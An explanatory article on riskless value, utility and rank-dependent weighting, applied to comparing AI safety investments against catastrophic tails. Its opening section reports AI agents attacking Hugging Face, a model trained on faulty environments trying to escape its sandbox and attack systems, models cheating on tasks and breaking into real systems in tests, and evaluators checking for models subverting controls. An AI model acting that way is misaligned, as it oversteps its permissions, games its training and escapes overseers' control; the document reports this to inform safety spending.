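# Riskless value and risk-weighted utility in comparing AI safety investments with catastrophic tails

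## The two scales and the decision they serve

Riskless value and risk-weighted utility are two ways of scoring the possible outcomes of a decision. Riskless value measures how good each outcome would be if it were certain to happen. Risk-weighted utility is an umbrella term for any score that also includes an attitude to risk, so two people who agree about how good every outcome is can still disagree about a gamble between those outcomes. The difference can matter a good deal in AI safety, because the main benefit of many investments there lies in the catastrophic tail, the low-probability end of the range of outcomes, where losses are extreme and may include human extinction.

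### One budget and several uncertain measures

A funder, laboratory or government that wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI must choose how to divide its limited money, staff and computing power among several options. The measures that such bodies took in 2025 and 2026 illustrate this choice.

Some of the money goes to research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In 2025 a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists launched a global fund for it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In the UK government press release about the fund, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". A funder has to award grants before it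 knows which project may change a great deal, and most may change little.

Containment and monitoring take computing power and time. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the statement in August.

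Outside evaluation has so far needed only a few people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models, had started to receive much the same access as Anthropic's employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them.

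The clearest example of a single budget is Anthropic's workforce in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated researchers from model training into safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new features. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) for about a month, and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults, such as tasks a model could cheat on.

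Anthropic writes only that it suspects its quality control "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents", but it does have some evidence. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations that model tried to break out of its sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to hold it) and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The faults therefore matter, but a planner would also need to know the probability and size of the real incident that the clean-up averted, and simulations of this sort cannot provide either.

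The other measures are no easier to score. In a later assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe, and called the field "unsettled science". The benefit of outside evaluation is also in doubt. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. When an evaluation finds nothing, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether there was nothing to find or the evaluators could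 not see enough.

The costs of these measures come in pounds, weeks, engineers and shares of compute, most of which an accountant could convert into money. The benefits have no common unit, so to compare the measures an analyst needs a score for outcomes and a rule for combining scores with probabilities.

### Lotteries, expectations and kinds of scale

Decision theorists call any option with uncertain results a lottery, and describe it as a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A research grant and a training pause are both lotteries in this sense. The probabilities in textbook examples come from coins and dice, but there is hardly any record of past frequencies for AI safety measures, so their probabilities are mostly somebody's judgement.

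The usual way to summarize a lottery is to multiply each outcome's score by its probability and add the products, which gives the lottery's expectation. An even chance of scoring eight or zero has an expectation of four.

Expected scores are meaningful only if the scores represent more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose a programme could end badly, middlingly or well, and an analyst scores these outcomes 0, 4 and 10. An even chance of the bad and good outcomes has an expected score of 5, so the analyst recommends it over a certain middling outcome. A colleague who scores the outcomes 0, 7 and 10 ranks them in the same order but recommends the certain middling outcome, because 7 is greater than 5. If the scores represent only order, they form an ordinal scale, and the two analysts recommend different things without disagreeing about anything of substance.

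On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86), which has a different unit and zero. Converting scores in this way doesn't change how options rank by expectation. If the first analyst doubles every score and adds three, the gamble still ranks higher, with an expected score of 13 against 11. An interval scale does not support the claim that one outcome is twice as good as another, because that depends on where the zero is.

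Riskless value and the utility in economics textbooks are both interval scales, but the differences they measure are not the same. James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin, two management scientists, found a simple way to show this.

### Three oranges for certain

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, imagine a person, here called Ann, who can have either three oranges for certain or an even chance of eight oranges or none. She prefers more oranges to fewer, and she finds the two offers equally good. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so Ann would give up one orange, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. By the standard definition in economics, which goes back to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, she is risk averse.

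But suppose that, with no gamble involved, going from zero oranges to three matters exactly as much to Ann as going from three to eight. If zero oranges have a value of 0 and three have a value of 1, then eight must have a value of 2, because the two steps are equal. The gamble's expected value is half of 2, which is 1, the same as the value of three oranges. Ann's indifference therefore comes entirely from valuing additional oranges less, and the uncertainty itself has no effect on her choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

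The scale with 0, 1 and 2 on it is riskless value, or v. It assigns scores to outcomes so that the difference between two scores shows how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to the other. In Dyer and Sarin's definition, v(w) − v(x) is greater than v(y) − v(z) exactly when the preference for w over x is stronger than the preference for y over z. Only the unit and the zero point can be chosen freely.

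Utility, or u, is the score that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced, and an analyst infers it from a person's choices between lotteries. The analyst gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, that the person considers exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. Ann has already said that an even chance is as good to her as three oranges for certain, so three oranges have a utility of 0.5. If she is consistent, the expectation of u will rank every lottery over oranges as she does.

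For Ann, three oranges lie halfway up both scales, and v and u agree apart from the unit, but the two scales can differ. Suppose that Ben feels the same as Ann about each extra orange, but would accept as few as two oranges instead of the gamble. Suppose also that two oranges have a value of 0.7 for both of them. Ben's certainty equivalent, the certain outcome that he judges exactly as good as the gamble, is then worth 0.7 in units of v, while Ann's is worth 1. Since they value oranges alike, the difference of 0.3 comes from Ben's relative risk attitude, which is the attitude to risk that remains after accounting for diminishing value. In this case, Ben is relatively risk averse.

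A person can also be risk seeking relative to his own values while the standard test counts him as risk averse. Suppose someone with the same v would sell the gamble for three and a half oranges but no less. That is below the expected four, so he is risk averse in Pratt and Arrow's sense. Given his values, though, he likes the gamble more than a neutral person would. Dyer and Sarin point out this possibility, which is a good reason not to infer someone's attitude to risk directly from his choices.

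### Two ways of building in an attitude to risk

An analyst who wants to represent Ben has two devices to choose from, and "risk-weighted" covers both.

The analyst can bend the outcome scale and leave the probabilities unchanged. Ben gives two oranges a value of 0.7 on a scale that tops out at 2, which puts them 35% of the way up. Their utility is 0.5, because he finds them as good as an even chance of the best outcome. Low values count for more on the bent scale than on the straight one, and gains near the top count for less. The bent scale is von Neumann and Morgenstern's u, and a function that turns v into u describes the bend.

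The analyst can instead leave the outcome scale unchanged and adjust the probabilities. If Ben treats a 50% chance of eight oranges as a 35% chance, the gamble comes to 0.35 times 2, which is again 0.7. Rank-dependent utility is a family of rules that work this way, weighting each outcome by its probability and by its place in the order from worst to best.

Ben's one answer fits both descriptions equally well. It takes more questions, with other probabilities and other outcomes, to tell them apart.

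Choosing among lotteries over oranges does not require separating riskless value from risk attitude, as Dyer and Sarin say, because u already ranks the lotteries. The separation is useful when several people contribute to one decision. In large applied problems, analysts often get the scores for different criteria from different experts. If each expert supplies a utility, the total may combine several incompatible attitudes to risk that nobody chose. Dyer and Sarin would have the experts supply only v, and would then apply a single relative risk attitude, either one the experts agree on or that of the person responsible for the decision. This advice also suits a government that asks one specialist about containment and another about alignment research. The specialists may know how good the outcomes of their own measures would be, but they have no special standing to decide how much risk the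 public should bear.

### Why there are two scales

For a long time there was only one utility scale. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, traces expected utility back to Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Both implicitly assumed that money has utility for a person whether or not a gamble is on offer, so the same number could be used for certain and risky outcomes.

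Economists gave up that number at the start of the twentieth century. According to Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Vilfredo Pareto and others saw that if utility only has to explain what people buy and at what prices, it only needs to capture the order of their preferences. Any rescoring that keeps the order explains the same purchases. In 1936 Franz Alt and others showed that utility can be given an interval scale if we also accept judgements about strength of preference, such as preferring $10 to nothing more strongly than $110 to $100. But these judgements rest on introspection rather than observed choice, and most economists regarded them as meaningless. Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for the ordinal view, which prevailed.

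Von Neumann and Morgenstern then recovered an interval scale in 1944, using only choices between lotteries. Their scale, u, looked so much like the old utility that many readers took it for the same thing. Arrow denied in 1951 that u stood for any "intrinsic amount of good" in an outcome, and in 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed the belief that it measures strength of preference as a fallacy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own view is less clear. They wrote of comparing differences in utility, but explained in a footnote that this was only a convenience of speech. Wakker reads them as leaving open whether their scale might one day acquire a meaning outside gambles.

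From the 1970s, some decision theorists revived the old scale, called it value, and used it alongside u. Dyer and Sarin's paper is part of that work. Not everyone accepted that two scales were necessary. The economist John Harsanyi held that preferences between lotteries should depend only on strength of preference, in which case u and v coincide. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. Wakker also wants a single scale for outcomes, but he would represent the remaining risk attitude in the probabilities.

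Wakker's most basic objection to keeping a separate v is that he doubts anyone can observe it. Dyer and Sarin largely concede this. They say that if strength of preference is a basic notion, the analyst has to rely on introspection, and no observed choice can verify the answers. Since u can be inferred from choices between lotteries, it has a real advantage over v for outcomes such as oranges or money. The advantage is much smaller for the outcomes at issue in AI safety, because nobody has a record of choices between lotteries over human extinction. An analyst who wants either scale has to ask people hypothetical questions and decide how far to trust their answers.

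## How utility is built from riskless value

An analyst measures riskless value by asking someone to compare steps between outcomes. For example, the analyst might ask the head of a laboratory whether going from a serious incident to a minor one matters more to her than going from a minor incident to none. With enough answers, the analyst can rank the steps and give each outcome a number, v, so that the differences in v follow the same ranking.

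### From an order of steps to a scale

Such numbers exist only if the answers are consistent. Bouyssou and Vansnick give conditions for this in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, a French paper on how v relates to u. The person must be able to compare any two steps, and her comparisons must not form a cycle. Reversing two steps must reverse their order, so if going up one step is the greater gain, coming back down it is the greater loss. Steps must also add up, so if each of two successive steps matters more than the matching step in another successive pair, the first pair must matter more overall.

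These conditions are not enough to make v an interval scale. Suppose there are only three outcomes, and the step from middling to good matters more than the step from bad to middling. The scores 0, 1 and 3 fit this order, and so do 0, 1 and 4. But a gamble with a 30% chance of the good outcome and a 70% chance of the bad one has an expected value of 0.9 on the first set of scores and 1.2 on the second. An analyst using the first set would therefore prefer the middling outcome for certain, while one using the second would prefer the gamble.

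Having enough intermediate outcomes greatly narrows the range of scores that fit a person's answers, because the person can divide a large step into smaller equal ones. In the theory that Dyer and Sarin use, any other scale that fits the answers must then have the form a·v + b, with a positive, so only the unit and the zero can be chosen freely. An analyst who lists only extinction, a survivable disaster and a safe outcome can't determine the scale this precisely. She needs intermediate outcomes, even imaginary ones, to find out how large the steps are.

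### Three ways to find v

Dyer and Sarin review three methods for eliciting v, and the simplest to carry out uses lotteries. Given four outcomes w, x, y and z, ordered from best to worst, the analyst asks the person to choose between an even chance of w or z and an even chance of x or y. If the person picks the first gamble, the analyst concludes that the step from x up to w is larger than the step from z up to y.

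This method assumes that people respond only to the value of a gamble's outcomes, so the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is always halfway in value between the two outcomes. Ben would accept two oranges instead of an even chance of eight or none, so the method places two oranges halfway up his value scale, although he actually places them 35% of the way up. The method therefore measures his utility, u, rather than his riskless value, v.

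Another method is to compare the steps using money. If three oranges are as good as no oranges plus £3, and eight oranges are as good as three oranges plus £2, the step from none to three is larger. This works only if the two goods satisfy what Dyer and Sarin call difference independence, meaning that how much a step in one good matters does not depend on the amount of the other. The value of oranges and money together is then the sum of their separate values. That may be roughly true of oranges and small change, but it fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the money and no payment added to extinction would make it as good as survival.

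An analyst who rejects both methods has to ask people to compare steps directly. Bouyssou and Vansnick describe several techniques for doing this. In direct rating, people score outcomes, and the gaps between the scores are supposed to show strength of preference. In bisection, the analyst sets the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 and asks which outcome lies halfway between them in value. That outcome scores 0.5, and repeating the question for each half gives 0.25 and 0.75. All these techniques assume that people have feelings about the size of steps and can report them accurately.

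Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, explain why an analyst might want these answers as well as answers about gambles. They describe a person who finds $1,500 for certain as good as an even chance of $5,000 or nothing. The $1,500 is $1,000 less than the gamble pays on average. She may value the first $2,500 far more than the second, or the uncertainty may make her nervous, and Bell and Raiffa ask how much of the $1,000 comes from each. They also note that in many studies, analysts ask only about strength of preference and then use the results to guide risky choices. To do that properly, they need a function that turns v into u.

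### The function that joins the scales

A certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result, so u and v must rank certain outcomes in the same order. Two outcomes with the same value have the same utility, and a higher value always brings a higher utility. Utility therefore depends on the outcome x only through its value:

u(x) = f(v(x)), where f is an increasing function.

Ann's attitude to the orange gamble came entirely from how she valued oranges, so her f is a straight line. Ben's f gives utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 at values of 0, 0.7 and 2. A straight line between the endpoints would give a utility of only 0.35 at a value of 0.7, so Ben's f bulges upwards, which indicates relative risk aversion.

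Dyer and Sarin use calculus to separate the two sources of a person's caution. Let x be an amount of money, and assume that the functions are smooth. Differentiating u(x) = f(v(x)) twice gives:

u'(x) = f'(v(x)) · v'(x)

u''(x) = f''(v(x)) · v'(x)² + f'(v(x)) · v''(x)

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one and changing the sign gives:

−u''(x)/u'(x) = −v''(x)/v'(x) + v'(x) · [−f''(v)/f'(v)]

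All three ratios have the same form, so it is convenient to write them as A with a label for the function. The result is then:

A_u(x) − A_v(x) = v'(x) · A_f(v)

A_u is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, the standard measure of risk aversion in economics. To avoid a small gamble with an average gain of zero, a person would pay roughly half of A_u times the gamble's variance. A_v measures how quickly the value of extra money diminishes with no gamble involved. Because of this decline, a small additional sum h is worth less than it would be if each dollar added the same value, and the shortfall is about half of A_v times h squared.

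A_f is the coefficient of relative risk attitude, which describes how the person treats gambles in units of value. Multiplying it by v'(x), the value of an additional pound, converts it from a coefficient per unit of value into one per pound. Since v'(x) is positive, a person is relatively risk averse exactly when A_u is greater than A_v.

The two coefficients can easily have opposite signs. Suppose Clara cares equally about every doubling of her money, so her value is the natural logarithm of x, where x is her money in thousands of pounds. Suppose also that f(v) is e to the power 0.5v, which makes her utility the square root of x. At £40,000, A_u is 0.0125 and A_v is 0.025, so the difference is −0.0125. On the other side of the equation, v' is 0.025 and A_f is −0.5, so their product is also −0.0125.

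Clara is now offered an even chance of £10,000 or £90,000. The average payment is £50,000, but the halfway point in value is £30,000, because going from £10,000 to £30,000 triples her money, as does going from £30,000 to £90,000. The average of the two utilities is the square root of 40, which is the utility of £40,000, so she would exchange the gamble for that amount. An economist would call her risk averse because £40,000 is less than the average payment, but she is risk seeking relative to her own values because it is more than £30,000.

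Clara's A_f is the same at every level of value, and this constant is called k. The table shows what people with her values but different attitudes to risk would accept for the same gamble.

| k | Utility of x | Certain sum as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | x | £50,000 |
| −0.5 | √x | £40,000 |
| 0 | ln x | £30,000 |
| 0.5 | −1/√x | £22,500 |
| 1 | −1/x | £18,000 |

The person in the top row judges gambles by their average payment. He is risk neutral in the textbook sense, but he must like risk in value just enough to cancel out the diminishing value of money. The term "relative risk aversion" can also mislead, because many economists use it for x times A_u, which measures caution about proportional changes in money or consumption. That measure is 0.5 for Clara and 0 for the person in the top row, and neither number is k.

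### Bell and Raiffa's case for a constant k

The derivation does not require A_f to be constant. According to Dyer and Sarin, Bell and Raiffa argued that it should be constant for a rational person. Bouyssou and Vansnick begin their explanation of the idea with money. Suppose someone finds 350 for certain as good as an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. If an analyst adds 50 to every amount, it seems natural that she would find 400 as good as an even chance of 1,050 or 50. This is plausible for small additions but doubtful for large ones.

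The condition looks more reasonable if the additions are in value. Being much richer changes what extra money is worth, but v already accounts for that. Ben finds a value of 0.7 as good as an even chance of 0 or 2, so he should find 1.7 as good as an even chance of 1 or 3. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the same condition, apparently independently.

The condition fixes the shape of f almost completely. If adding an amount d to every value never changes the ranking of lotteries, then f(v + d) and f(v) are two utility scales for the same preferences, and they can differ only in unit and zero. So f(v + d) = a·f(v) + b, where a and b may depend on d but not on v. Differentiating once gives f'(v + d) = a·f'(v), and differentiating again gives f''(v + d) = a·f''(v). The factor a cancels from the ratio −f''/f', which is therefore the same at v + d as at v. This holds for every d, so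 the ratio is a constant, k. The functions with this property, apart from changes of unit and zero, are:

f(v) = (1 − e^(−kv))/k if k is not zero

f(v) = v if k is zero

A single answer is then enough to find k. For Ben, k is about 0.64, which gives a value of 0.7 half the utility of a value of 2. That figure depends on the unit of v, so it can be interpreted only if the analyst says what one unit stands for. If the analyst rescales Ben's values so that eight oranges score 1 instead of 2, his k doubles to about 1.28, although his preferences haven't changed.

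Constant k also conflicts with some convenient assumptions. For example, an analyst might choose the exponential curves −e^(−x) for value and −e^(−2x) for utility, which make A_v equal to 1 and A_u equal to 2 at every level of wealth. But v' shrinks as x grows, so A_f has to grow without limit to keep the difference between A_u and A_v at 1. Dyer and Sarin point out that whenever A_u and A_v are constant and unequal in this way, A_f cannot be constant.

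A person might accept a gamble between middling and good outcomes but refuse one with the same differences in value if the worse outcome is a disaster. This is inconsistent with a constant k, but it is not obviously irrational. Defenders of a constant k can reply that she has understated how bad the disaster is, and that v should place it further below the other outcomes. The reply is fair if she agrees when the analyst asks her again about the certain outcomes. If she stands by her original values, the reply amounts to changing v to protect the theory.

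Dietrich (2025) gives a more formal defence in *Welfare vs. Utility*, using welfare where Bell and Raiffa use strength of preference. Dietrich derives a constant attitude to risk in welfare from the principles that preferences are consistent over time and that they depend on differences in welfare. Someone who wants k to vary would have to reject one of these principles.

Dyer and Sarin conjecture that someone acting in a given role has the same relative risk attitude towards every kind of outcome. A car buyer may be able to answer lottery questions about cost but find such questions about appearance baffling. If the conjecture is true, an analyst could infer f from his answers about cost and apply it to v for appearance, after putting both on a common scale. By the same reasoning, an analyst could infer a risk attitude from gambles over money or health and apply it to catastrophes, provided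 that v places all these outcomes on one scale and the attitude stays the same at stakes far outside anybody's experience.

### A yardstick instead of an axiom about rationality

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reach the same two forms of f by a different route. They imagine a second good that people can hold alongside money and that serves only as a yardstick for its value. The good has to satisfy two conditions:

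- *Yardstick under certainty.* The person ranks certain combinations of m pounds and y units of the yardstick by the sum v(m) + y. One more unit is always worth the same, however much money or yardstick she already has.
- *Yardstick neutrality.* If she holds a fixed amount of the yardstick for certain, that amount does not affect how she ranks gambles over money.

Alaoui and Penta also assume that her preferences over riskless combinations are continuous and that she prefers more of both goods to less. Her preferences over lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and agree with her preferences under certainty. The utility of a combination must then be f(v(m) + y), with f either linear or exponential. They write α for the constant called k here, and their formula for the risk aversion of u is the same as Dyer and Sarin's.

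If the person receives three more units of the yardstick, the total value of every possible outcome rises by three, and by neutrality her ranking of gambles stays the same. This is Bell and Raiffa's shift in value, produced here by adding units of a good. The certainty condition turns the willingness-to-pay method into an ideal case in which the values of the two goods add up.

Alaoui and Penta therefore don't have to claim that varying k is irrational. They defend neutrality by arguing that, without it, the usual utility of money would depend on an omitted variable, how much of the yardstick the person holds, and its meaning would be unclear. A sceptic could accept that consequence, because people's willingness to gamble with money may well depend on what else they have. It is also hard to think of a yardstick for catastrophes, because an extra unit would have to be worth as much after human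 extinction as before it.

The theory is easier to justify for companies. A firm that maximizes profit measures value in dollars, so v is the number of dollars. Many firms buy insurance, although economists usually conclude that a profit-maximizing firm must be indifferent to risk. In Alaoui and Penta's model, a firm can value every dollar equally and still have a positive k, in which case its utility for profit must be exponential.

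They also show that the shape of u can restrict the value of k. The exponential form has an upper bound when k is positive and a lower bound when k is negative. A utility function that rises without limit therefore rules out a positive k, and one that falls without limit rules out a negative k. A logarithmic utility function rises and falls without limit, so k must be 0. But these inferences depend on how the function behaves in the limit, and observed choices cover only a finite range, so an analyst who picks a logarithm because it fits the data well unintentionally sets k to 0.

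### Must the two scales coincide?

Harsanyi held that u and v coincide, and Wakker lists Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards among others who treat the two scales as one. On this view, k should be zero for everyone, and Ben has either misreported how he values oranges or chosen badly.

Bouyssou and Vansnick assume that a riskless value scale v and a utility scale u both exist, and that every lottery has a certainty equivalent. They prove that u and v are then the same scale, apart from unit and zero, exactly when the certainty equivalent of every 50–50 gamble lies halfway in value between its two outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not mention value, so they cannot imply this condition. Luce and Raiffa, Ellsberg and Fishburn were therefore right not to infer strength of preference from u without a further assumption.

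But some people think the further assumption is true. According to Dyer and Sarin, Rakesh Sarin found an equivalent condition. Suppose a coin flip decides between two outcomes, and a person ranks possible improvements to the heads outcome while the tails outcome stays fixed. The two scales coincide if and only if that ranking never depends on what the tails outcome is.

Someone who dislikes a wide spread of outcomes can reasonably violate this condition. Improving the heads outcome from middling to good widens the gap between the two outcomes if tails brings disaster, but narrows it if tails brings something excellent. That person may rank this improvement below another one in the first case and above it in the second. Dyer and Sarin note that this is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and with those of the statistician Leonard Savage.

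Allais also insisted that u and v must coincide, but he used the claim to attack expected utility. At a conference in Paris in 1952, he argued that a theory of risk must account for the spread of values around their average as well as the average itself. If u is the same as v, expected utility accounts only for the average, so Allais considered it far too restrictive. Some defenders of the theory, including Savage, denied that v existed or that anyone could measure it. Others, including Luce and Raiffa, answered that u and v are different scales, and that u already reflects a person's dislike of spread. Allais offered several proofs that the scales must be the same. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject the conclusion of one proof, and their analysis of shifts in value undermines another, because the condition on such shifts allows the exponential forms as well as the straight line.

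Bouyssou and Vansnick show that the scales can differ, but they doubt that a rational person has a good reason to let them. They ask how someone who has a clear v and accepts the axioms of expected utility could explain a gap between his u and v. He might mention regret, disappointment or the unpleasantness of bearing a risk, but every analysis of these feelings that they knew of led to a theory that breaks the axioms, strictly interpreted. They write that if something about risk justifies a gap and respects the axioms, nobody has presented it clearly.

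Dietrich answers that Harsanyi conflated two attitudes, one to risk in outcomes and one to risk in welfare. Diminishing welfare from money can explain caution about gambles over money, but it does not explain caution about gambles whose outcomes are already in units of welfare. A person may dislike those as a separate matter of temperament, and the exponential form shows that he can do so without violating the axioms. This proves that the position is coherent, but it does not really give Bouyssou and Vansnick the reason they asked for. An analyst who sets k above zero on the public's behalf should expect to be asked for a reason too.

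### When choices cannot reveal v

Clara's case shows why v is hard to observe. Her choices between lotteries fit a logarithmic v with k at −0.5 and a square-root v with k at 0 equally well. In both cases u is the square root of x, so no choice between money lotteries could distinguish them. The sum halfway in value between £10,000 and £90,000 is £30,000 if v is logarithmic and £40,000 if it is the square root. An analyst could ask Clara which is right, but would have to rely on her answer.

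Some economists don't think such questions make sense. Bouyssou and Vansnick recall that Allais asked his subjects whether their preference for inheriting 400 million over 200 million was more intense than their preference for 300 million over 100 million. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would respond by asking what the question meant.

Bouyssou and Vansnick reply that in many cases people's perceptions plainly go beyond a ranking. They add that u is less reliable than it looks, because its shape can depend heavily on the type and order of the lottery questions. In their view, both scales are partly constructed during the interview. An analyst can still use them to help someone reach a decision, as long as that person accepts the principles behind them. This defence works best when the person answering the questions also has to live with the decision.

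Other replies try to infer more from choices. Alaoui and Penta argue that a firm's choices under risk reveal k directly, because its v is already known. They add that for individuals, an analyst can look for a real good that approximates the ideal yardstick. Dietrich shows that if the attitude to risk in welfare is constant, choices between lotteries determine v except for its unit, its zero and k. An analyst who knows u but distrusts introspection could therefore calculate v for several values of k and check whether the decision changes.

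## Putting the risk attitude into the probabilities

Rank-dependent utility represents caution without the function f. It leaves v unchanged and weights bad outcomes by more than their probabilities and good outcomes by less.

### Building the score from the worst outcome up

Suppose a gamble has three outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and v₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The analyst starts with v₁, because the result will be at least that good whatever happens. She then adds the improvement from v₁ to v₂. The chance of getting at least that far is p₂ + p₃, but she multiplies the improvement by r(p₂ + p₃), where r is the probability weighting function. Finally, she adds the improvement from v₂ to v₃, multiplied by r(p₃). The score is:

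v₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) · (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) · (v₃ − v₂)

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is the expectation of v. If r(p) = p^a with a above 1, each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the analyst is risk averse.

The rule's best-known defender is the philosopher Lara Buchak, who calls her version risk-weighted expected utility. Her utility corresponds to v here. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she uses r(p) = p² to score a gamble with values of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The result is 3 + 0.49 · 2 + 0.16 · 1 = 4.14, while the expectation is 4.8. Rearranging the sum gives a weight of 0.51 to the worst outcome, 0.33 to the middle one and 0.16 to the best.

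If someone plays the gamble twice, the squared probability 0.16 is the chance of getting the best outcome both times, and 0.49 is the chance of getting at least the middle outcome both times. The score is therefore the average value of the worse result. With a = 3, it is the average value of the worst result in three plays.

This much caution can easily change a decision. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) compares a dull, stable job worth 4 with a start-up that has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the job's. Its risk-weighted value is 3.10 with r(p) = p², which is less than the job's 4, and 4.88 with r(p) = √p, which favours good outcomes.

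### Why single probabilities are the wrong thing to weight

Transforming the probability of each outcome separately, without regard to its rank, can violate stochastic dominance, as Wakker (1989) shows in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*. Psychologists tried this seemingly simpler method from the 1940s onwards, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used it in the original version of prospect theory in 1979.

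Suppose an option has an even chance of yielding a value of 10 or 9, and an analyst weights each outcome by the square of its probability. The option's score is 0.25 · 10 + 0.25 · 9, or 4.75. If the better outcome falls from 10 to 9, the option yields 9 with probability 1, and its score rises to 9. The analyst would thus prefer a certain 9 to an option that never yields less than 9 and may yield 10. The rejected option stochastically dominates the certain 9, because its chance of reaching any given level of value is at least as high and for some levels is higher.

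Taking square roots instead produces the opposite mistake. The even chance of 10 or 9 then scores about 13.4, more than a certain 10. Wakker shows that every increasing weighting function except r(p) = p leads to one of these errors in some cases, mainly because the weights no longer add up to one.

Peter Fishburn published the problem in 1978. According to Wakker, the economist John Quiggin also noticed it, and a general formula of Allais's helped him find the solution he published in 1982. Quiggin applied the weighting function to the chance of getting a given outcome or anything better. The weight of each outcome is then the difference between two successive values of r, and the weights must add up to one. The even chance of 10 or 9 scores 9 + 0.25 · 1 = 9.25, which is between its two outcomes, as it should be. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*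 that an r that always increases gives every possible outcome a positive weight, so improving any outcome raises the score, and a dominated option can't score higher than the option that dominates it.

Menahem Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987) derives a closely related rule. It replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of the probabilities in lotteries, with a condition on mixtures of the payments. In Yaari's theory, money counts at face value and all the caution comes from how the probabilities are weighted. If payments are measured in units of v instead of pounds, the theory gives the rule described here.

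### A small catastrophe counts about a times

Let p be the probability of the worst outcome. The chance of doing better is 1 − p, which counts as (1 − p)^a. The worst outcome gets what is left:

1 − (1 − p)^a ≈ a · p, when a · p is small

At a = 2, a catastrophe with a 1% probability gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which is also the chance that at least one of two independent plays of the gamble ends in catastrophe. The table compares the weights of bad outcomes with those of equally unlikely good ones.

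| Probability | Weight if worst, a = 2 | Weight if worst, a = 5 | Weight if best, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |

The rule lowers the value of long shots much more than it raises the value of precautions. At a = 2, eliminating a 1% chance of the worst outcome counts for almost twice as much as it does by expectation, while a 1% chance of the best outcome counts for a hundredth as much. A funder who adopts the rule out of concern about catastrophes may therefore find that its largest effect is to lower the value assigned to research grants with a small chance of a breakthrough.

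The multiplier for the worst outcome never exceeds a, however bad that outcome is. There is also a limit to how high a can reasonably be. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that one may reasonably care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half, but hardly more. At that limit, r(0.5) is 1/6, so a is about 2.6 in the power form. A 1% chance of catastrophe then gets a weight of about 2.6%. An analyst who thinks a one-in-a-million catastrophe should dominate a decision will have to justify this mainly by the very low value that v assigns to it.

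As *a* grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Under ordinary maximin, improvements to other outcomes don't count. Easwaran avoids this by letting the weights add up to infinity, so that the worst outcome takes priority but the others still matter when the options' worst outcomes are equal.

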